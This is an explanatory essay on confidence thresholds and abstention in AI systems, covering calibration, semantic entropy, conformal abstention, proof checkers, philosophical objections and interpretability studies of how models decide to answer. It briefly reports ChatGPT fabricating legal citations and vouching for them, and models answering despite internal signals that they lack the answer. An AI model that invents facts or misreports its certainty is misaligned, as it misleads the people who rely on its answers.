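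Dorst thinks people do believe such predictions, because it is natural to say "I think your ticket will lose". But that may show only that they hold the weaker kind of belief, which is compatible with doubt. Dorst allows that there may be a stronger attitude that rules out the alternatives, but denies that it is belief. On that view, the threshold may be right for belief but too low for assent.

### Many claims at once

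David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, concerns an author who has checked every claim in a book but writes in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and that errors occur independently. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can reasonably assert each claim, but not that the book is free of errors.

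An AI system that writes long reports is in the same position. Whether it should apply the threshold to each claim or to the whole report depends on how its errors do harm. If each error does separate damage, the expected scores add up, and the system can judge each claim by itself. With L = 9, each 99% claim has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, so all 300 are worth including even though about three will be false.

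One error can ruin an entire computer program or chain of calculations. If 300 steps must all be right and the confidence threshold for the whole is 90%, the steps must be about 99.96% reliable on average. A system that checked only whether confidence in each step exceeded 90% could approve a result that was almost certainly wrong.

### Why calibration is not warrant

The derivation treated p as the true probability that the candidate is correct. In practice, a system has only its confidence, and designers usually check whether that confidence is calibrated. A system can pass this test without any evidence about the case at hand, like the forecaster who announces 30% every morning.

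A shop's chatbot might answer the question "Will my parcel arrive tomorrow?" without ever looking at the tracking records. Because 80% of the shop's parcels arrive the next day, it says yes to every customer with 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 3, its average score is 0.2, so the threshold rule allows every answer, including a yes to a customer whose parcel has been stuck in customs for a week.

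The average can also hide a group of customers whom the answers harm. Suppose half the parcels are domestic and half are international, and 95% of the domestic ones arrive the next day but only 65% of the international ones do. The chatbot scores 0.80 per domestic answer and −0.40 per international one. It should stop answering questions about international parcels, but designers couldn't tell this from its overall calibration. They can catch such problems by checking calibration separately for each kind of question, if they know which kinds to separate.

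Philosophers who tie justification to reliable processes would say that the chatbot's answers have a degree of warrant. Levi allows people to acquire beliefs from a process they know to be reliable, but he distinguishes the process's chance of avoiding error from how well the evidence supports a particular hypothesis. The shop's record strongly supports the claim that about 80% of parcels arrive the next day, but it contains no specific information about this customer's parcel, just as the odds in a lottery contain none about a particular ticket.

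### A threshold for action

These objections show that a threshold does not define warrant, but a designer can still use one. L/(1 + L) is the confidence above which giving an answer is better on average than giving none. Levi thinks probability is needed to work out the expected results of a choice but is a poor measure of how well evidence supports an answer. If probability were the measure, the best-supported answer to "Which breed is it?" would always be "one of the four", which is certain to be true but uninformative.

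The system can also choose what to commit to. It has excellent evidence that the ticket-holder's chance of winning is one in a million, so it can tell her that instead of saying that she will lose. The chatbot can tell a customer that most parcels arrive the next day but that it has not checked this one.

Requiring evidence about the particular case is useful even if the threshold already gives the best average score, because that average holds only while conditions stay the same. If a strike cuts next-day deliveries to 30%, a chatbot that keeps saying yes to everyone will score 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 per answer. A chatbot that reads the tracking records could see that the parcels have not moved.

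## Designs that separate candidate answers from commitment

A system can apply a confidence threshold only if it produces a candidate answer before committing to one. IBM's Watson, the computer that beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, worked this way. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers, looked for evidence for and against each, and used that evidence to calculate its confidence in each one. It buzzed in only if its confidence in the best candidate exceeded a threshold, which varied with the state of the game.

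Watson could stay silent on ordinary clues, but in the final round every contestant must write an answer. The category was US cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks signalling its low confidence. It lost only the $947 it had bet before seeing the clue.

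Watson first found candidate answers, then decided whether to answer. A designer can also put that decision before the search or make it part of the search.

### Abstaining classifiers

Schuster compares these options using a program that classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign from two measurements, the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points. The program learns from tumours with known diagnoses by finding the line that best separates malignant from benign tumours on a graph of the two measurements.

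A filter before the predictor compares each new tumour with the training examples and, if it is too unlike all of them, rejects it without running the predictor. This design treats similarity to known cases as warrant, and it needs only the measurements, not the diagnoses. It works well for catching faulty measurements and kinds of tumour missing from the training data. But it misses ambiguous cases, because a tumour in a region where malignant and benign examples overlap resembles plenty of training examples and passes the filter, even though the two measurements can't settle its diagnosis. A filter can also reject cases that the predictor would have got right. For example, a filter for a dog classifier trained only on summer photographs may reject a husky in the snow. The designer should then add some winter photographs to the training data.

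In a threshold design, by contrast, a second component acts after the predictor has classified every tumour as if it had to answer. If the predictor classifies a tumour as malignant with a probability of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, the second component withholds the answer. Here the predictor's own confidence serves as warrant. This catches ambiguous tumours, which lie near the line between benign and malignant, but it can fail badly on the cases that a filter would catch. Suppose a technician's mistake makes the measured size of a nucleus ten times too large. Many classifiers are more confident the further a case is from the line, so the program may classify this tumour as malignant with near certainty. A cautious designer would use both a filter and a threshold.

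Some designers have the system reject a fixed share of cases, such as the least certain 10%, instead of setting a threshold. This keeps the human experts' workload predictable, but the system will decline some easy cases when most are easy and accept some doubtful ones when many are doubtful.

The remaining option is a single predictor with three outputs: "malignant", "benign" and "abstain". People can label some examples "abstain", and the predictor learns that output from them, just as it learns the other two from diagnosed tumours. It draws two lines on the graph, with a region for abstaining between them. The warrant for an answer is that the case doesn't resemble those that people thought the program should decline. Labelling takes a lot of time, and people may label the wrong cases because, as Schuster points out, cases that are difficult for a program are often easy for a human expert,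 and vice versa.

The program can also learn to abstain without such labels if its designer changes the training loss. Ordinarily, a wrong classification adds a loss of 1 and a correct one adds nothing. The designer adds a smaller loss, α, for abstaining. Suppose α is 0.2 and ten training tumours have almost the same measurements, but seven are malignant and three benign. Calling them all malignant gives a loss of 3, while abstaining on all ten gives a loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the program learns to abstain. If nine were malignant, calling them all malignant would give a loss of only 1, so the program would learn to do that instead. By Chow's rule, ideal training gives the same result as a threshold of 1 − α, which here is 0.8.

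With two equally likely diagnoses, α has to be below one half, because otherwise a random guess would be no worse than abstaining. The designer also has to choose α before training, so if the hospital later decides that errors are more serious than it had thought, it has to retrain this kind of program, whereas it could raise a threshold in a moment. The program also learns nothing about regions of the graph without training examples, so it may still be confident about the nucleus that is ten times too large.

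Schuster describes a test of what such a program learns. Researchers gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, although no training image had the label "abstain", and a map of the parts of the image that most affected its decision highlighted the smudge. Abstaining was sensible because the labels of smudged images were unreliable in training. But the smudge hides very little of the image, and the same classifier might later abstain on a clear photograph because of a mark on the lens.

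### Agreement among sampled answers

A language model that has learned to output "I don't know" is like the predictor with an extra output, since abstaining is one of the things it can write. Other designs leave the model unchanged and check its answers afterwards, as in the ideal process that Wen and colleagues describe. One of these designs asks the model the same question several times. Because a model usually draws its words at random, its answers may vary if it is making them up, but they should agree if it has learned the answer.

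*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure of this disagreement called semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues collected ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model can judge this.
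3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c.

The simplest estimate of P(c) is the share of the sampled answers that fall into group c. Here are three calculations with invented samples:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Ten ways of saying Paris | −1 × ln 1 = 0 |
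| What is the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug? | Seven say KRAS G12C, three say KRAS G12D | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Ten different expansions | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 |

The second step makes the measure useful. If the system compared exact wordings, ten ways of saying "Paris" would also score 2.30, and the system would treat a well-known fact as a fabrication.

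Researchers often compare such measures by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were early ones such as Llama 2, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers can make the same comparison with any model whose answers vary.

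Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The system put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication. Questions with several good answers cause a similar problem. If someone asks for a European capital, a model that replies "Paris" half the time and "London" the other half is always correct, but its answers still fall into separate groups.

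### Conformal abstention

The designer still has to decide how much disagreement is too much, because a semantic entropy of 0.61 is not a probability of error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets this limit with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use performance on past cases to give a guarantee about the next one.

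They begin with a calibration set of questions whose answers they know. The model answers each question several times. The system picks the answer that agrees with the most others, and uses the number of matches as its score. For this purpose, two answers can match if they are equally correct, so "Paris" and "London" need not count as a disagreement. The system will give its answer if the score reaches a cut-off and abstain otherwise. The designer chooses the lowest cut-off for which

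(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r

where n is the number of calibration questions, "wrong answers" is how many of them the system would answer wrongly with that cut-off, and r is the highest acceptable rate of error. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system gets the new question wrong. With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the designer can accept up to nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

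The method guarantees that the probability of answering a new question wrongly is at most r. This probability is averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give too low a cut-off. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also derive stricter versions of the guarantee that hold with high probability. In their experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. It abstained much less than methods based on the probabilities of the model's words on a dataset with long answers, and did about as well as them on short trivia answers.

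The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that shuffling them all would not change the probabilities. This holds when all the questions are random draws from the same pool. If a company calibrates a chatbot on last year's customer questions and then launches a new product, the assumption fails, and the rate guaranteed across the stream of questions may no longer hold.

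The limit also applies to the error rate over all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose a system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong. Its error rate is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but a quarter of the answers people receive are false. Someone who wants most of the answers to be reliable needs a limit on the error rate among the answers given.

### When a model repeats one mistake

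Agreement among a model's answers is not good evidence that they are correct when the model makes the same mistake every time. A person who has believed a popular misconception since childhood will also give the same answer whenever they are asked. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets disagreement as a sign that the model lacks a stable underlying belief. On that reading, agreement suggests only that the model has a stable belief, which may be false.

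*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty into two parts. The first is the spread of answers under a given model, which semantic entropy measures. The second comes from not knowing whether that model is the right one, and drawing more answers from it does not reveal this uncertainty.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated mistakes by drawing 15 extra answers to each question and picking out the errors on which all the answers agreed. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at telling correct answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.46 at telling them from repeated errors, which is worse than chance.

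That second figure is hardly surprising, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their complete agreement. More worryingly, methods that don't measure agreement also did worse on these errors. The best of these methods was a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal calculations whether its answer is correct. It scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on repeated ones, so some mistakes seem to look much like knowledge even in the model's internal calculations.

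Repeated mistakes can also make conformal abstention useless. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time to 10% of questions, and the error limit is 5%. These wrong answers have the highest possible agreement, so any cut-off that accepts some answers will accept them too. The method can keep its guarantee only by declining every question.

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's calculations too. Combining the two probes raised the score on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

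### External checkers

A second model can serve as an external checker, a separate component that has to pass a candidate before the system commits to it. The warrant for an answer is then that it passed the check, and this warrant is weaker if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model that produced the candidate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, and the checker passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It passes 855 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so 0.6% of the answers it passes are wrong. If it shares many of the first model's mistakes and passes half of the wrong candidates, that figure rises to 5.5%.

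Mathematics has much better checkers. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before, no matter how plausible the argument sounds to a language model.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some results were checked more than others, and OpenAI warned that some of those without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

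The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The faulty argument had almost certainly not passed a complete formal check, since Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. The two dependent papers could still have passed, because a proof checker can accept a proof that assumes an earlier result, even if that result has lost its support.

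The three withdrawals amount to about 0.4% of the manuscripts, but these are only the problems found in a day, and mathematicians may take years to read the rest. If OpenAI had required every result to pass a formal check, it would probably have avoided the withdrawals, but it would also have held back every result without a formal proof, and many of these are presumably correct. The lack of a formal proof is no reason to think a result is false, since it may only mean that nobody has translated the argument into code yet.

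Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the paper's description of it. If someone translates a conjecture carelessly, the program may prove something easier. Most questions have no such checker. A chatbot can look up PGGB in a register of organisations, but the register may be incomplete, and no program can certify that a treatment suits a particular patient. In such cases, the result of a check is also fallible evidence, so the designer needs a threshold for accepting it too.

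### Whether a rejected candidate is already an answer

Schuster argues that designs with a separate filter or threshold do not suspend judgment at all. The predictor answers a first question, such as whether a tumour is malignant, exactly as it would if it had no way to abstain. The threshold then settles a second question, whether that answer is certain enough. When the system abstains, it is responding to the second question and has already answered the first, whereas a person who suspends judgment stays neutral on the first. Schuster adds that the predictor and the threshold are arguably two separate systems, so neither is assessing its own evidence.

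By contrast, a single predictor with an extra "abstain" output responds to the original question by abstaining. Schuster distinguishes two ways of training it. If it is trained on labels that include "abstain", abstaining is one more correct answer, rather like "this tumour belongs to neither class". If it is trained with a loss for abstaining, it abstains because the evidence is unclear, which comes closest to human suspension of judgement.

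Descartes would have disagreed about the threshold for judgment. He held that there is no judgment until the will assents, so a predictor's output would be only a candidate. The Stoic sage also asks about the conditions in which an impression arose, and suspends judgment about the original matter if the answer is unsatisfactory. For the Stoics, asking whether an impression is good enough is how a careful person decides whether to assent.

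Spinoza's view would help Schuster more. If having an idea already means affirming it, then a predictor that produces "malignant" has already affirmed that answer. But Spinoza also thought that a person suspends judgment by perceiving that her idea is inadequate, and a low confidence score could play the role of that perception.

The claim that a system with a threshold is never undecided also depends on whether the program picks an answer before or after checking the threshold, which is an unimportant detail. Suppose the predictor gives "malignant" a probability of 0.55 and "benign" 0.45. The system can pick "malignant" first and then compare 0.55 with the threshold, or it can check whether either probability reaches the threshold and pick an answer only if one does. Both versions give the same output for every tumour, and the two probabilities already represent indecision in both, so it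 would be strange if only the second could suspend judgment.

How the rest of the system uses the candidate matters more. If a hospital's scheduling software reads "malignant" from the predictor and books an operation before the threshold component has run, the system has committed to that answer, even if it later displays "I don't know". If only the threshold component can read the candidate, the system has not committed to anything. A designer can check this by tracing where the predictor's output goes.

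Schuster is right about the filter, though. A system that rejects a tumour before the predictor runs has not assessed whether it is malignant, so it is more like a person who refuses to take up a question than one who has weighed it. Rejecting an input this way can still be right, as when a dog breed classifier is given a picture of a cat.

Schuster also prefers the single predictor because it learns when to abstain, while a programmer usually sets the threshold. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the programmer also sets α, which determines how confident the predictor has to be. The single predictor's abstentions are easier to explain, since it can identify the features that made it abstain, such as the smudge. A system with a threshold can often report only that its confidence was too low.

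### Whether an optimising system can follow a norm

Some philosophers and scientists think that such comparisons give language models far too much credit. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a chatbot cannot follow norms at all, including the norm against asserting things without warrant. The target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the rankings as a single score, and the chatbot then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The argument goes like this:

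1. To follow a norm, a system must treat some boundaries as fixed, and not give them up for a large enough benefit.
2. It must also have a mechanism that stops it at such a boundary. The boundary itself has to trigger this mechanism, without any comparison of expected rewards.
3. The training combines all values into one score, and the resulting system always produces what scores highest.
4. Such a system will therefore trade away any boundary at the right price, and has nothing that could simply stop it.

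For example, if accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma thinks this explains *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT had told them the cases were real when they asked.

The second premise rests on a regress argument. If a system monitors its reasoning with more reasoning, that reasoning needs its own monitor, and so on. Sarma concludes that the alarm must work without inference, as pain does when it makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. Frede's worry about the clarity of Stoic impressions involved the same kind of regress.

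Sarma considers several replies, including the functionalist one that if a system behaves exactly as a norm-follower would, there is no reason to deny that it follows norms. (Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects.) Sarma answers that a witness and a recording of her may produce the same words, although only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. But a functionalist can easily tell them apart, because they function differently. If a lawyer shows the witness a photograph that contradicts her, she may withdraw her statement, while the recording will keep playing.

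The third premise is also doubtful. Training selects a model for its high scores, but the finished model answers a question by computing probabilities for the next word, without using the score. Sarma accepts that evolution selected human brains for reproductive success but produced mechanisms with a logic of their own, and that people do not calculate their reproductive success at every step. Training could likewise have produced mechanisms in a language model that respond to missing evidence as such. Whether it did is an empirical question that a description of the training cannot answer.

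Sarma's specification also seems to allow an external checker. Sarma describes the missing mechanism only by its function, which is to interrupt the process directly when a boundary triggers it. If a designer connects a language model to Lean and releases only proofs that pass, a failed check stops the answer however highly the model rates it, and user satisfaction can't change the result. Sarma replies that external filters manage an instrument but don't make it an agent. That may be correct, but it depends on whether the checker counts as part of the system. Sarma allows that institutions can be agents, and an institution's auditors often work in a different department from the people they audit.

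The objection applies to a confidence threshold. The rule L/(1 + L) sets the threshold according to the penalty for errors, so a system that follows it will accept any risk if the penalty is low enough. James would not have minded, since he thought everyone has to weigh truth against error. A designer who uses stakes to choose a threshold of 90% can still have the system treat it as fixed and refuse to answer at 89%, even if the user insists.

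### Whether language models judge

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models make judgments. They describe a model writing an answer as a random walk through a network of words, guided by learned probabilities. On this view, the same process produces true and false continuations, and nothing inside the model distinguishes them. They identify seven ways in which models fall short of human judgment, including a lack of perception, goals of their own and causal understanding. The most relevant here is the lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which in their view makes a model's "I'm not sure" just another phrase. They write that people can refrain from judging, but "LLMs must predict".

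A language model must produce a next word, but it doesn't have to commit to an answer, because that word can be the beginning of "I don't know". In this sense people are in the same position, since a witness who declines to answer still has to say or do something. Models also vary greatly in how often they decline. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong answers on Artificial Analysis' recall test would be hard to achieve if the model had to answer every question.

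Describing the output as a random walk also doesn't show that no judgment is involved. The probabilities at each step come from a long calculation on everything written so far, and the description doesn't specify what that calculation does. We could also describe a doctor's speech as a series of words with certain probabilities, without learning whether she had examined the patient.

The experiments on detecting errors are better evidence that a model's internal states differ between true and false answers. Without such a difference, Tan and colleagues' probes should have scored about 0.5. They scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors, and still reached 0.73 on repeated errors about science after training on a different set of questions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that language models know more about what they don't know than earlier research indicated, but "don't know they know" it.

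*Managing Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that machines could suspend judgment in the full sense, because awareness of one's own uncertainty need not be exclusive to people. A functionalist would agree if a system's estimate of its evidence controlled what it asserted and changed when the evidence did. A system with a threshold meets part of this description, but it falls short if its confidence doesn't respond to evidence about the particular case, like the shop's chatbot that promises every customer a parcel tomorrow.

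Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry that people who use chatbots may stop weighing evidence themselves, even if the answers are right. A search engine gives them a list of documents to compare, while a chatbot gives them one finished answer. This risk doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, but a designer can reduce it by showing users the rejected candidates, or the result of the check, along with the answer.

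The probes also don't prove that language models monitor themselves. A probe is a separate program that researchers trained on thousands of marked answers. A model may contain signs of its own errors that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use, just as a thermometer can show a fever that the patient hasn't noticed.

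## What happens inside a language model before it answers

Probes can detect signs of error inside a language model. To find out whether the model uses these signs, researchers have to change them and see whether its answers change too. If the answers do change, the model may evaluate an answer before committing to it, even though nobody designed it to.

### Giving GPT-4o the option to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for these two stages in a four-phase experiment. They worked mainly with GPT-4o, released in 2024, and repeated much of the work on Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models. These models are now old, and they had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

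In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered three people and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave the option it chose. The raw probabilities were much too extreme, so they rescaled them using another 1,000 questions.

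They measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that would pass at every possible confidence threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, the same score that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

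AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked, so it doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. GPT-4o's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

In the second phase, GPT-4o received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

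| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Overall, this is an improvement only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than giving about 1.5 right ones.

The researchers then worked out what threshold GPT-4o seemed to be using. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which is the right threshold if one error cancels out about 3.3 correct answers. A different prompt might have produced a different threshold. The cut-off was also very soft. The fitted curve is roughly

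P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − 0.77)/0.20))

where C is the confidence from the first phase. At 57% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about 73% of the time, and at 97% it would still abstain about 27% of the time. A strict threshold would give 100% and 0%.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether question difficulty, question wording, or how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia might explain GPT-4o's abstentions instead of its confidence. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.106 on a scale where 0 means no help in predicting abstention and 1 means perfect prediction.

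### Steering a model's confidence

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase the researchers tried to change confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, because they needed access to its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

The researchers averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where its preference was weaker. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then used activation steering, adding or subtracting a small multiple of this difference while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

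Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence or the rule Gemma uses to turn confidence into a decision. The researchers estimated that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26.2% from a change in the decision rule. These shares are approximate because the effects do not add up exactly in this kind of statistical model.

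This is weaker evidence for two stages than it may seem. The measure of confidence included the probability of the abstention option. Since Gemma chose whichever option was most probable, moving probability away from abstention is almost the same as deciding not to abstain. The researchers also derived the steering from differences in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the steering may have changed the decision itself rather than an earlier estimate of whether the answer was right. They did show that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it abstains.

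### Telling a model which threshold to use

The fourth phase is better evidence. The researchers told GPT-4o to judge its confidence privately and answer only if that confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. If weighing and deciding are separate, the confidence from the first phase and the stated threshold should each affect whether GPT-4o abstains. Both did, about equally strongly. GPT-4o could not have adjusted its first-phase confidence to suit a threshold it had not yet seen.

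But GPT-4o followed the instruction badly. According to the fitted model, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the stated threshold was about 1.80 × its confidence − 97.6.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Stated threshold at which it should start abstaining | Stated threshold at which it abstained half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

A designer who writes "answer only if you are 46% sure" in the prompt could therefore get a model that behaves as if the threshold were 80%. Gemma erred in the other direction with the same prompt, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase, so their results concern models that do abstain.

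### Evaluating an answer after giving it

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its earlier answer and asked how confident it was. These stated confidences were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of when each of the four models would abstain. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the best option.

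*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates where a model's stated confidence comes from. A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer automatically and retrieve the result later. In most of the experiments, the input to Gemma 3 27B contained a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a new line and then the place where it had to state its confidence.

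The evaluation appeared at the new line after the answer. When the researchers copied the activations there from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, Gemma stated a lower confidence, although its question and answer had not changed. When they blocked its access to the question and answer as it stated its confidence, the stated confidence barely changed, so Gemma was not recalculating it at that point. Activations at the new line explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words together explained only 10%. Most of these results also held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

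Steering Gemma just before it began its answer had no effect on its stated confidence, so in this setting the evaluation that produced the stated confidence came after the answer. If a chatbot writes directly to the user, the user has already seen the answer by then. A designer can solve this by having the model draft an answer out of the user's sight, evaluate it, and only then release it or abstain.

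In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's activations already contained much information about its confidence before it answered. This may be because the prompt listed the four options, so Gemma could compare them from the start. But the activations poorly predicted whether its answer would be right (AUROC 0.59). A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer even when that confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right.

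### The commit-abstain margin

An ordinary chatbot has no fifth option to pick, so it abstains by starting to write something like "Unfortunately, I don't have enough information". Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment before the first token. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unclear", "Sorry" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin:

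margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model's best answering token scores higher than its best abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so the answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

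The researchers tested ten small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Of these, some were about things nobody knows, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others needed several documents, one of which was missing.

The AUROC of the margin is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. It averaged 0.811, so the models' internal states contained information about which questions they could answer. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment, which means answering despite internal signals that the question is unanswerable. They see it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

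The 27% figure probably overstates the problem as they define it. An AUROC of 0.811 shows that the signals exist on average, but they may have been absent on some of the questions the models wrongly answered.

The models also made the opposite mistake about as often. Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest rate of unsupported commitment, at 11%, but its margin favoured abstaining on 45% of the answerable questions. The models' margins often fail to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a bias towards answering is only part of the problem.

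### Finding the components behind the margin

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions, some positive and some negative. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that mattered most to it with a method called causal gating:

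1. Give each of the most promising components a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on).
2. Adjust all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From those settings, push every dial towards 0. The components that stay on anyway are "commitment-promoting".
4. Go back to the settings from step 2 and push every dial towards 1. The components that stay off anyway are "abstention-promoting".

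They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only the components that got the same label at least eight times. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically made up about 5% of a model's components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. Over the first 70% of the layers, there were on average 2.5 of them for every abstention-promoting one. Even when a model abstained, its running total usually favoured an answer for the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstaining often comes too late and is too weak to overturn the commitment that has built up. The pattern is much clearer in some models than in others. On average, abstention-promoting components came later by 14% of the model's depth in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

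### An awkward result

If the labels are right, removing the abstention-promoting components should make models answer more, and removing the commitment-promoting ones should make them abstain more. The first prediction held on average. Models switched from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of the questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. But two models account for much of this average, and four of the ten switched to abstaining more often than to answering.

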